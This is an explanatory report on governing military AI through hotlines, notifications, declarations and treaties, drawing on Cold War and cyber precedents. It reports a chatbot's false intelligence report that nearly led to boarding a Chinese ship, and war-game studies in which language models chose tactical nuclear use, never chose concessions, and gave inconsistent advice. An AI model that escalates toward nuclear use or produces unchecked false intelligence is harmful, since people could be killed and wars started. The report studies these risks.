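# Confidence-building measures, declarations and treaties as ways to govern military AI

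## What are these instruments, and what dangers of military AI are they meant to reduce?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of machine learning and other AI by armed forces, for tasks from sorting intelligence to steering drones. States have four main instruments for limiting its dangers. They can take voluntary steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They can disclose what their systems do and what rules govern them. They can make public commitments, alone or with others, or conclude a treaty that binds them under international law. Diplomats developed all four for older weapons and have been trying to adapt them to AI since the 2010s. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons are mainly concerned with protecting civilians and upholding the laws of war. Rival powers mainly fear inadvertent escalation, a conflict that starts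 or grows although neither side intended it.

### What armed forces use AI for

Armed forces now use AI to collect and analyse intelligence, recommend targets, support command and control (the passing of information and orders), steer drones and vessels, and do office work, according to the defence journal War on the Rocks (2026). Cyber units also use it to search software for weaknesses. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to speed up military use of AI. His department later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

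Nearer the fighting, American operations run on the Maven Smart System, a platform that takes in more than 179 streams of data. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterward. Air Force Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran with the help of software that generated strike coordinates, and that operators in Ukraine fly drones that handle part of the targeting themselves.

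These examples include both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, a distinction that matters for every agreement about military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions, and a commander decides. PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* describes such systems as tools that combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted messages. Suppliers also make this distinction. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose Claude model the US military used, refused to remove its safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI.

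The line is clear on paper but less clear in a headquarters. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. Many officers share that load, but Manson worries that they are becoming less able to cross-check what the software gives them, even though a commander formally makes each final call. Research on ordinary users suggests a similar problem. Defense One (2026) describes work at the Wharton business school which found that people rely on a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, a tendency the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

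### Three routes to an unwanted war

The simplest danger is that a system fails. A system whose training data were thin, or that meets conditions its designers did not foresee, can do well in trials and then go badly wrong. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that data are scarcest for some of the events that matter most. For example, there is little data from real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. How much a failure matters depends on where it happens. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, contrasts a mistake in mission planning, which may cause no trouble between the two sides, with a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace when tension is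 already high.

A system can also cause a crisis while doing exactly what it was programmed to do, because the other side misreads its actions. Soldiers on a disputed border can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system of their day could understand guidance that broad. Today's language models handle such instructions much better, but the rest of the argument still holds. A commander who sends an autonomous system into a standoff has committed in advance to responses that may look foolish at the time. A rival that sees a drone advance cannot tell whether a head of government ordered it or a rule in the software produced it. Drones under remote human control have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

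Another danger is that combat could move faster than people can follow. American writers call this "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity". Each side hands decisions to machines because it expects the other to do the same. Friendly fire, a civilian death or a commander's poor judgement, all routine in war, could then set off a chain of responses before anyone had time to stop it. Officers who act on software's advice without pause create much the same danger, even without autonomous weapons.

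AI could also make war less likely. CNAS acknowledges that better intelligence analysis might help states judge a rival's strength, which would remove one common cause of war. That depends on how reliable the analysis is, and the best-known case so far is discouraging.

### The false report of spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

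According to CNN's account, retold in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report and sent it on. Nothing in the report seems to have alerted readers that AI had been used, and officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the underlying material and found the error.

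The story rests on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own, as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* also notes. The most widely repeated claim, that the report "almost started a war", is one person's judgement. A boarding might have led only to an angry protest from Beijing. But several sources support the account that an armed operation against a nuclear power's shipping was under way based on a false document.

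The case involves all three routes. The software failed, and the polished format helped the error get quickly past people who might have caught it. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen a deliberate seizure, with no sign that a chatbot's mistake was behind it. No autonomous weapon was involved and humans were making the decisions, so a rule requiring humans to make every decision to use force would have changed nothing.

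People also make grave errors without AI. When a US missile struck an Iranian school in late February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children, many critics immediately blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people instead. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators later found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange data. Outsiders can seldom tell how much AI contributed to a given mistake, which would complicate any scheme for states to report AI incidents to one another.

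### Language models in war games

Because real crises are rare, researchers have put language models into simulated ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which models played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 permitted actions. The models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, at times to nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn they announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it, on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In 95% of games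 both sides made nuclear threats or put forces on alert, which falls well short of using the weapons. All-out nuclear war came about three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice because a random accident pushed an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the scale.

Those accidents bear on the danger of misreading. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that it was an accident. The opponent saw only the action, as a real government would.

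For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked eight AI models for advice in 151 scenarios. They posed the scenarios in many variants, repeated every variant five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in under 2%. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the state seeking advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

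Payne's 86% and the benchmark's 2% measure different things. Payne counts whether a model ever crossed the threshold in a game of up to 40 turns against an armed opponent, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers to single questions. Jensen and colleagues also had no human experts answer the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are more warlike than people would be. Their most troubling result for decision support may be the models' inconsistency, which a staff officer who asks a question only once would not see. All five runs of the same crisis question gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions some runs recommended a nuclear option and others did not.

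### The security dilemma, and what rivals still share

States field systems they do not fully trust partly because of the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and both end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. Software adds to the problem because a rival can count missiles from orbit but cannot see how good a targeting program is, and so tends to assume the worst. States are then tempted to cut short test and evaluation, the checks by which a military establishes that a system works as intended. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, but they feared a "race to the bottom" on safety. Hegseth's 2026 strategy came with a promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", which is at least the kind of pressure they had in mind.

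Despite this rivalry, neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a war set off by a faulty program, and War on the Rocks notes that China's own 2021 position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation. This common ground is limited because a threat can be more frightening when the state making it has given up some control over carrying it out. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible. A government that sees its rival's fear of accidents as leverage will not want to remove that fear entirely.

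### Four instruments, three properties

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other, without limiting their forces. A typical measure is giving advance notice of a large military exercise so that neighbours do not mistake it for an invasion. A famous example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Puscas separates measures about capabilities (what a state has) from measures about behaviour (what it does with them).

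A transparency measure is a state's disclosure of doctrine, rules, tests or deployments so that others can judge what its military AI does. For example, a defence ministry might publish its rules for approving autonomous weapons. Many writers, including CNAS, treat transparency as one ingredient of confidence-building, but either can exist without the other. A state may publish its rules for its own voters and allies rather than for rivals, and a hotline can work between governments that disclose almost nothing.

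A declaration is a public commitment that is politically but not legally binding. A state can make one alone (a unilateral declaration) or together with other states (a mutual declaration). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. New START, which expired in February 2026, was one such treaty. It capped the long-range nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy and let each inspect the other's bases.

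| Instrument | Does it inform or restrain? | Does it bind in law? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | Informs | Usually not | Partly: a rival notices if the notice never comes, but not what the notice leaves out |
| Transparency measure | Informs | Usually not | Only as far as outsiders can compare the disclosure with practice |
| Declaration | Restrains, by promise | No | Rarely; most contain no means of doing so |
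| Binding treaty | Restrains | Yes | Only if the parties agree on verification |

A legally binding treaty does not necessarily provide for verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its commitment. The Biological Weapons Convention binds most of the world's states but has no inspection system. A weaker instrument is not always the worse choice. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, which makes them hard to enforce, but Puscas observes that this has also at times encouraged states to take part and comply, because they give up little by joining.

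The instruments also act at different times. Notice of a drone patrol can prevent others from misreading it, but does nothing about a faulty classifier. Published testing rules might expose careless practice months before a crisis, if someone reads them and the military follows them. In the case of the Chinese ship, a hotline could not have stopped an analyst from trusting a chatbot, but it could have let an American officer ask Beijing about the cargo before anyone boarded, if the officer was willing to reveal the suspicion and believe the answer.

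## What did earlier confidence-building measures achieve?

The idea that rival governments need a quick way to contact each other dates from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the American and Soviet governments exchanged messages through embassies and telegraph offices, and one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in English. Both governments concluded that they could have gone to war while waiting for a message. Over the following decades they set up a hotline, rules for ships that meet at sea and schedules for announcing military exercises, and other states copied these measures.

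It is hard to say whether these measures prevented a war. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that few major wars have started by accident, so sixty years without a nuclear war doesn't show whether hotlines worked. Collisions, near misses and unannounced manoeuvres are more common, so they are a better test of the measures' effect.

### The hotline in two wars

Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened at the end of August. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones, using a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators an exact text to work from.

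The Moscow–Washington hotline was first put to serious use on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Johnson. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled having to order his staff to extend the line to the White House. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful one concerned the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June, killing 34 of the crew. Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship. Soviet ships nearby would see American warplanes heading for the fighting, so he told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate the attack. The message was useful because Johnson had an innocent explanation, Kosygin had reason to want one, and it could arrive before anyone acted on what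 they saw on radar.

Two days later Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The two governments used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but not for the gravest message of that war. On 24 October the Soviet ambassador passed on a letter in which Leonid Brezhnev raised the possibility of sending Soviet troops to Egypt unilaterally. In response, the United States put its forces, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert worldwide. It did not explain the alert over the hotline because it wanted Soviet intelligence to notice and worry. War on the Rocks credits the hotline with helping to prevent miscalculation in both wars. The exchange about the *Liberty* supports that claim well, but at the worst moment of the 1973 war Washington chose to alarm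 Moscow rather than reassure it.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s Soviet warships began to follow American ones closely. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the US destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. The United States proposed talks, and on 25 May 1972 the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

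The agreement governs how crews behave when they meet, without limiting how many ships either side may have or where they may sail. Ships must keep well clear of each other, and a ship that shadows another must stay far enough away not to hamper it. Crews may not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. Ships exercising near each other use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft. Each side gives several days' warning of activities that could endanger shipping. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and naval officers meet once a year, largely out of public view, to review the past year's incidents.

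CNAS concludes that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. The figures usually cited are rough estimates from American naval officials, who put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 between mid-1982 and mid-1983.

Détente, the thaw in US-Soviet relations of the early 1970s, does not fully explain the fall in incidents. It may have helped, since Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement at the same Moscow summit where President Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on nuclear missiles, and two governments trying to get along might have told their captains to behave even without a document. But détente was over by 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and if it had been the only cause, incidents should have climbed back. The lower figure comes from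 one of the coldest stretches of the Cold War, during which the navies kept holding their reviews.

That is good evidence, though not proof. It consists of two counts by one of the two navies, with no published definition of a serious incident. Crews had also had fifteen more years of practice working near each other. The annual meetings may have helped them learn, but nobody can separate the two effects now.

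The agreement could not prevent a deliberate collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships pushed against the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed, and the Soviet crews had orders to push them out. Each side understood what the other was doing. The dispute ended in 1989, when the two governments agreed on what the law of the sea allowed.

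### Announcing exercises in Europe

European governments had a recent reason to distrust military exercises on land, because the armies that crushed the Prague Spring in 1968 had spent that summer holding manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both blocs agreed to announce their large manoeuvres in advance. They tightened the terms in Stockholm in 1986 and again in a series of Vienna Documents, the latest in 2011.

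| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus up to 15 visits to check data on its units |

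The Helsinki terms were voluntary, and the Soviet Union did not always follow them. In September 1981, while the Polish trade union Solidarity was challenging its communist government, the Soviet Union announced an exercise called Zapad-81 without saying how many troops would take part. Western governments put the number at about 100,000. At Stockholm the participating states agreed to require such details and to allow inspections that the host could not refuse. An inspection team could enter the country within 36 hours of asking and had 48 hours to inspect. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which the Soviet Union would not have allowed a few years earlier.

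Under the Vienna Document, states exchange data every year on the size, location and main equipment of their forces. If a neighbour's troops do something unusual, a state can demand an explanation, which the neighbour must give within 48 hours.

After the Cold War, few European armies held exercises large enough for the rules to apply, so compliance was easy. The rules mattered more once Russia had something to hide, and Russia evaded them before eventually abandoning them. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for that year's Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers from all participating states. Western officials believed the true figure was several times higher. The Vienna rules also exempt snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops, from the 42 days' notice. Russia held snap exercises with tens of thousands of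 soldiers, including one near Ukraine in February 2014.

In February 2022, with well over 100,000 Russian troops around its borders, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia gave none and invaded less than two weeks later. In 2023, according to War on the Rocks, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the document.

War on the Rocks argues that such measures have some value even when a state breaks them, because the breach can serve as early warning. This was partly true in 2022, when Russia's refusal to answer a letter was a public sign of trouble. But American and British intelligence had already been warning of an invasion for weeks, and the unanswered letter did not change the minds of the governments that doubted them.

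### A channel for routine messages

By the 1980s the hotline was still reserved for heads of government, but most of what the US and Soviet militaries needed to tell each other was too routine for a president. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Officers staff them around the clock and send each other messages in fixed formats. Many of the early messages gave notice of ballistic missile launches, so that the other side's radar operators would not mistake a test for an attack. The two sides later also used the centers to exchange arms control notifications, including more than 25,000 under New START.

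This traffic is valuable largely because it is routine. People who use a line every day know how to use it, and a message on it does not in itself signal a crisis.

In June 2013 presidents Obama and Putin extended the centers' work to cyber incidents, so that each government could ask about intrusions that seemed to come from the other's territory. They also agreed that their computer emergency response teams would exchange technical data and that a direct voice line would connect senior officials. The best-known use of these arrangements, according to War on the Rocks, came on 31 October 2016, when Obama warned Putin over the hotline about hackers interfering in the US presidential election, then a week away. But Washington believed that Moscow was interfering on purpose, and a channel built to clear up misunderstandings could do little more than deliver the complaint.

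### What happened between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China started later, with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which set up regular meetings about safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct like those of 1972. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. In the first hours the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, could not get Chinese officials to return his calls.

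The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In November 2014 they signed two memoranda. In the first they promised to notify each other of major military activities, and in the second they set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea. They added rules for encounters in the air a year later. Much of the second memorandum repeats existing international rules for avoiding collisions and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the Pacific had adopted earlier in 2014. Its prohibitions resemble those of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

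Encounters between Chinese and American forces do not seem to have become safer under the memoranda, as they should have if the text were what mattered. According to CNAS, Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ones on several occasions, including near a disputed reef in 2018 and in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of US aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. This count, like the Cold War ones, comes from one side only, but it rose while the memoranda were in force and relations were souring.

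Comparison with US-Chinese encounters weakens the favourable reading of the Soviet case. The Soviet and American navies shadowed each other across the world's oceans, so each was sometimes harassed and each gained from restraint. Most US-Chinese encounters take place near China, in waters and airspace where Beijing disputes what American forces may do. A Chinese pilot who flies too close to an American aircraft may be carrying out a policy of discouraging American flights there. From Beijing's perspective, rules that make American patrols safer also make them easier to continue. Chinese commentators have compared crisis arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

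Beijing has also withheld the talks themselves during disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the maritime safety meetings, the annual defence policy talks and calls between regional commanders. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channels reopened only after presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and the maritime safety meetings resumed the following April.

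CNAS reads this record as a disagreement about what channels are for. It says China treats military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, while American officials think they matter most when relations are worst. There is a similar difference over verification, where China tends to see trust as a condition for letting others check, and Western governments hope that checking will produce trust. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls a call that the Chinese military did not connect, and warns that a hotline could go unused in the same way in a politically sensitive incident involving AI. The warning applies to the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026.

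Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They cite the 1998 agreement as evidence that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The agreement has outlived the EP-3 collision and the break of 2022, and meetings restarted quickly once the presidents wanted them to. But the meetings stopped in August 2022 even though they were regular and narrow in scope. Good design seems to help a dialogue resume after a political quarrel, but not to keep it going during one.

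China and India had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their soldiers still killed each other in clashes that began in 2020. They fought with fists and clubs, not firearms, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have saved lives in this way. Both sides have since broken the agreements regularly, and some Indians now regard them as nearly meaningless. CNAS also warns that violating one agreement can undermine the others, and that a violation can become an excuse to escalate in a crisis.

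### Cyber: the nearest precedent in software

Cyber operations resemble military AI more than anything the Cold War diplomats dealt with, because satellites can't see malware or a targeting program. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes other difficulties with cyber operations. States hire outsiders to do their hacking, or plant clues that point to someone else. Code that an intruder leaves inside a power company's network may be there for spying or for sabotage in a later war, and the victim often can't tell which.

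UN negotiations on cybersecurity began in 2004. In 2015 they produced eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure and should respond to requests for help. Regional bodies developed the confidence-building measures, starting in 2012 with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which also oversees the Vienna Document. By Pleil's count, five more organisations have followed, including the UN in 2023. Typical measures are contact lists, exchanges of national strategies and joint workshops.

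The main practical result of the UN's negotiations on ICT security is a global directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for each participating state. Setting it up took twenty years from the first negotiations. The UN invited governments to join in January 2024, and 92, a little under half of its members, had named contacts by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The UN sends the contacts test messages, known as pings, to check whether they respond.

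Delegates reviewed progress in July 2026 at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the permanent forum that has replaced a series of temporary groups. Argentina's delegate said that the UN directory's success would depend less on test pings than on whether states trust it enough to use it when something happens. Vanuatu's delegate said that in small administrations the same few officials must look after the directory, a separate network under the cybercrime convention, the technical teams' own contacts and regional arrangements. In that delegate's view, confidence comes from knowing what will happen when someone uses a channel, regardless of how many channels there are. At least in smaller states, the same officials would also have to handle any new AI hotline.

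Tonga reported one success. After an attack on its health system in 2025, partners it already knew sent help quickly, and Tonga, Australia and New Zealand then jointly named the attacker in public. These governments were friendly, and evidence that the measures have calmed rivals is much harder to find. Pleil observes that no operation in which one state posed as another has yet led to escalation, so there are no failures against which to measure the directory.

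Pleil finds more broadly that the measures were easier to write than to carry out. Negotiators looked for wording that everybody could accept and left the practical steps for later. Outsiders can follow progress on measures that call for something concrete, such as naming a contact, but mostly not on those that call for an exchange of views. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, makes a similar point about the eleven norms, which depend on what governments do at home after agreeing to them.

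Norms for how states behave in cyberspace have not stopped state-linked hacking. Hurel recounts in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* that 193 states met in New York in July 2025 to finish a five-year round of talks on responsible behaviour. Within weeks, Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked hackers had been breaking into organisations through a flaw in its SharePoint software, and that the victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

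A promise between two governments did little better. In September 2015 presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. ChinaTalk calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China, and the deal looked successful for a while. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain a good part of it. As with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the promise came when behaviour was already changing for other reasons, which in this case weakens the argument that the pledge caused the fall.

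Cyber diplomacy has still proved durable. The UN's high representative for disarmament told the July session that states had regularly reached consensus on cyber security even when the wider political climate was bad. Russia, which has stopped sharing data on its army, still wants to improve the UN directory and hold cyber exercises under UN auspices, while also pressing for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). But the need for consensus has limited what the talks produce. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) found little new in the final report of the 2025 round, and the permanent forum inherits the long-running dispute between states that want to carry out the existing rules and those that find them insufficient.

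Researchers are now asking how much of this would suit military AI. Lopez Conte (2026), in the UNIDIR study *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to the cyber talks for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence building. Vignard, in *Promoting Responsible State Behavior on the Use of AI*, asks whether the UN's approach would be enough, or whether it is too slow and leaves out the engineers and companies that build the systems. Speed looks like the more serious concern, because machine learning went from an academic specialty to being used to pick targets in a war in the twenty years that the UN needed to get from its first cyber talks to a directory. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that Cold War measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them. They still thought talks could help militaries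 learn, before a war, how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of conflict.

A directory of contacts would be easy to copy for military AI, but the calls would be different. A government whose hospitals or power stations are under cyberattack knows that something is wrong and has good reason to call. When a military's own AI misidentifies a target or a drone leaves its patrol area, often only the side that made the mistake knows it was one, and it would have to admit this to its rival. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. However, such accidents are extremely rare and very hard to conceal, while mistakes by military software are common and easy to hide.

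## What would confidence-building measures for military AI consist of?

Most proposals for military AI adapt the Cold War measures, as Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney advised in 2020. Rival states would exchange information, give notice of planned military activities, follow rules when their forces meet, and keep a channel open in case of accidents. Few people have worked out the details. At a 2023 CNAS workshop on the subject, one participant guessed that the people in the room had spent more hours on it that day than everyone had spent on it before. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports this guess; its publisher, Founders Pledge, was one of the project's funders.

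### Words, failures and tests

Information exchange starts with vocabulary, because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not represent their governments) on AI in national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team wrote its own list of terms instead of a joint one, so that people on either side can look up what the other means. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest autonomy as an early topic, since it is a matter of degree and has no agreed definition.

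States need not define AI before they develop confidence-building measures for its military use. In May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups to discuss possible measures. Some worried that AI has no clear definition, but others pointed out that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. *A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a second UNIDIR study of the subject, describes the exchange.

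It is harder to agree on what counts as a failure. Puscas sorts the risks of AI into those of the technology itself (unsafe behaviour, cyberattack, poor interaction between people and machines) and those for world security (miscalculation, escalation, the spread of weapons). A shared list of incidents would need finer categories, and real accidents often fit several. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in their *Workshop Proceedings* from a meeting that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, organised, put part of the blame on the ship's Aegis combat system. They write that it first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and that the crew kept believing this after the system had corrected the error. The US Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked properly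 and that the crew had misread it under stress. American accounts still differ on whether the machine or the people failed, so two rival governments are unlikely to agree on such a question within days of an accident.

Principles for test and evaluation are meant to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. In Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, counts five AI races between the United States and China and says this is the one the United States should probably avoid. Horowitz and Scharre, in their 2021 paper for CNAS, suggest that governments publish how they test military AI without publishing the results. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to hold them while keeping its own private. A published standard also helps ministry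 officials who want more testing, because they can point to it when someone wants to skip a step.

Horowitz and Scharre raise the main objection, which is that if the measure works, rivals will field more reliable weapons. They answer that states can share general procedures while keeping technical methods secret, and that each state must decide whether it fears a reliable rival system more than an erratic one. In a peacetime standoff the erratic system is surely worse, because it could start an unintended war. Once a war has begun, a government would probably prefer its enemy's weapons to fail.

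Disclosure may also help after an accident. Developers of large AI models publish system cards, which describe what a model is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests. Shoker and colleagues argue that if a military had disclosed a flaw in this way, its later claim that the flaw caused an incident would be more credible. The argument holds up well, since a government inventing an excuse after a collision could not have published it months earlier. But an enemy could also use a published flaw to plan an attack, and the OpenAI–Berkeley participants noted that adversaries have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

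Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file regular forms on their biological research. Puscas reports that few do so consistently, mainly because they are unwilling, and that some file wrong information only because their agencies do not coordinate. A rival can easily mistake such errors for concealment.

### Giving notice

A state gives notice reliably when it fears being misread more than it values surprise. If the United States misread a Russian missile launch, both countries would be in danger, and Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept announcing its launches through the risk reduction centers after it invaded Ukraine.

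Horowitz and Scharre want states to share information about autonomous systems they are sending into disputed areas. It is less clear what states should count. The Vienna Document counts troops and tanks, but a few lorries can carry a swarm of several hundred drones, with hardly any soldiers nearby. A threshold for swarms could count the craft in the air at one time or the craft under one control system. A rival would struggle to check either number. In CNAS's 2024 report on uncrewed systems, Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander, writes that outsiders cannot readily verify how many such craft are in an area, because many are small and some are hard to detect. The numbers are also growing. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

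Announcing how boats behave may be more useful than announcing how many there are, because a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight without any boat moving. If a navy tells its neighbour that its patrol boats now keep 500 metres away from warships instead of 1,000, the neighbour's captains can use that information.

A state that notifies a rival claimant of a drone exercise in disputed waters can appear to be asking for permission. States could avoid this by broadcasting the notice to all ships, as governments already do for gunnery practice and other hazards.

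### Rules for encounters

The most developed idea is the "international autonomous incidents agreement", which Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 and modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set out how a state's autonomous ships and aircraft behave near those of other states and how the two militaries consult when questions come up. It could also include a hotline for incidents. It need not be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think states should write it down so that everyone knows what to expect.

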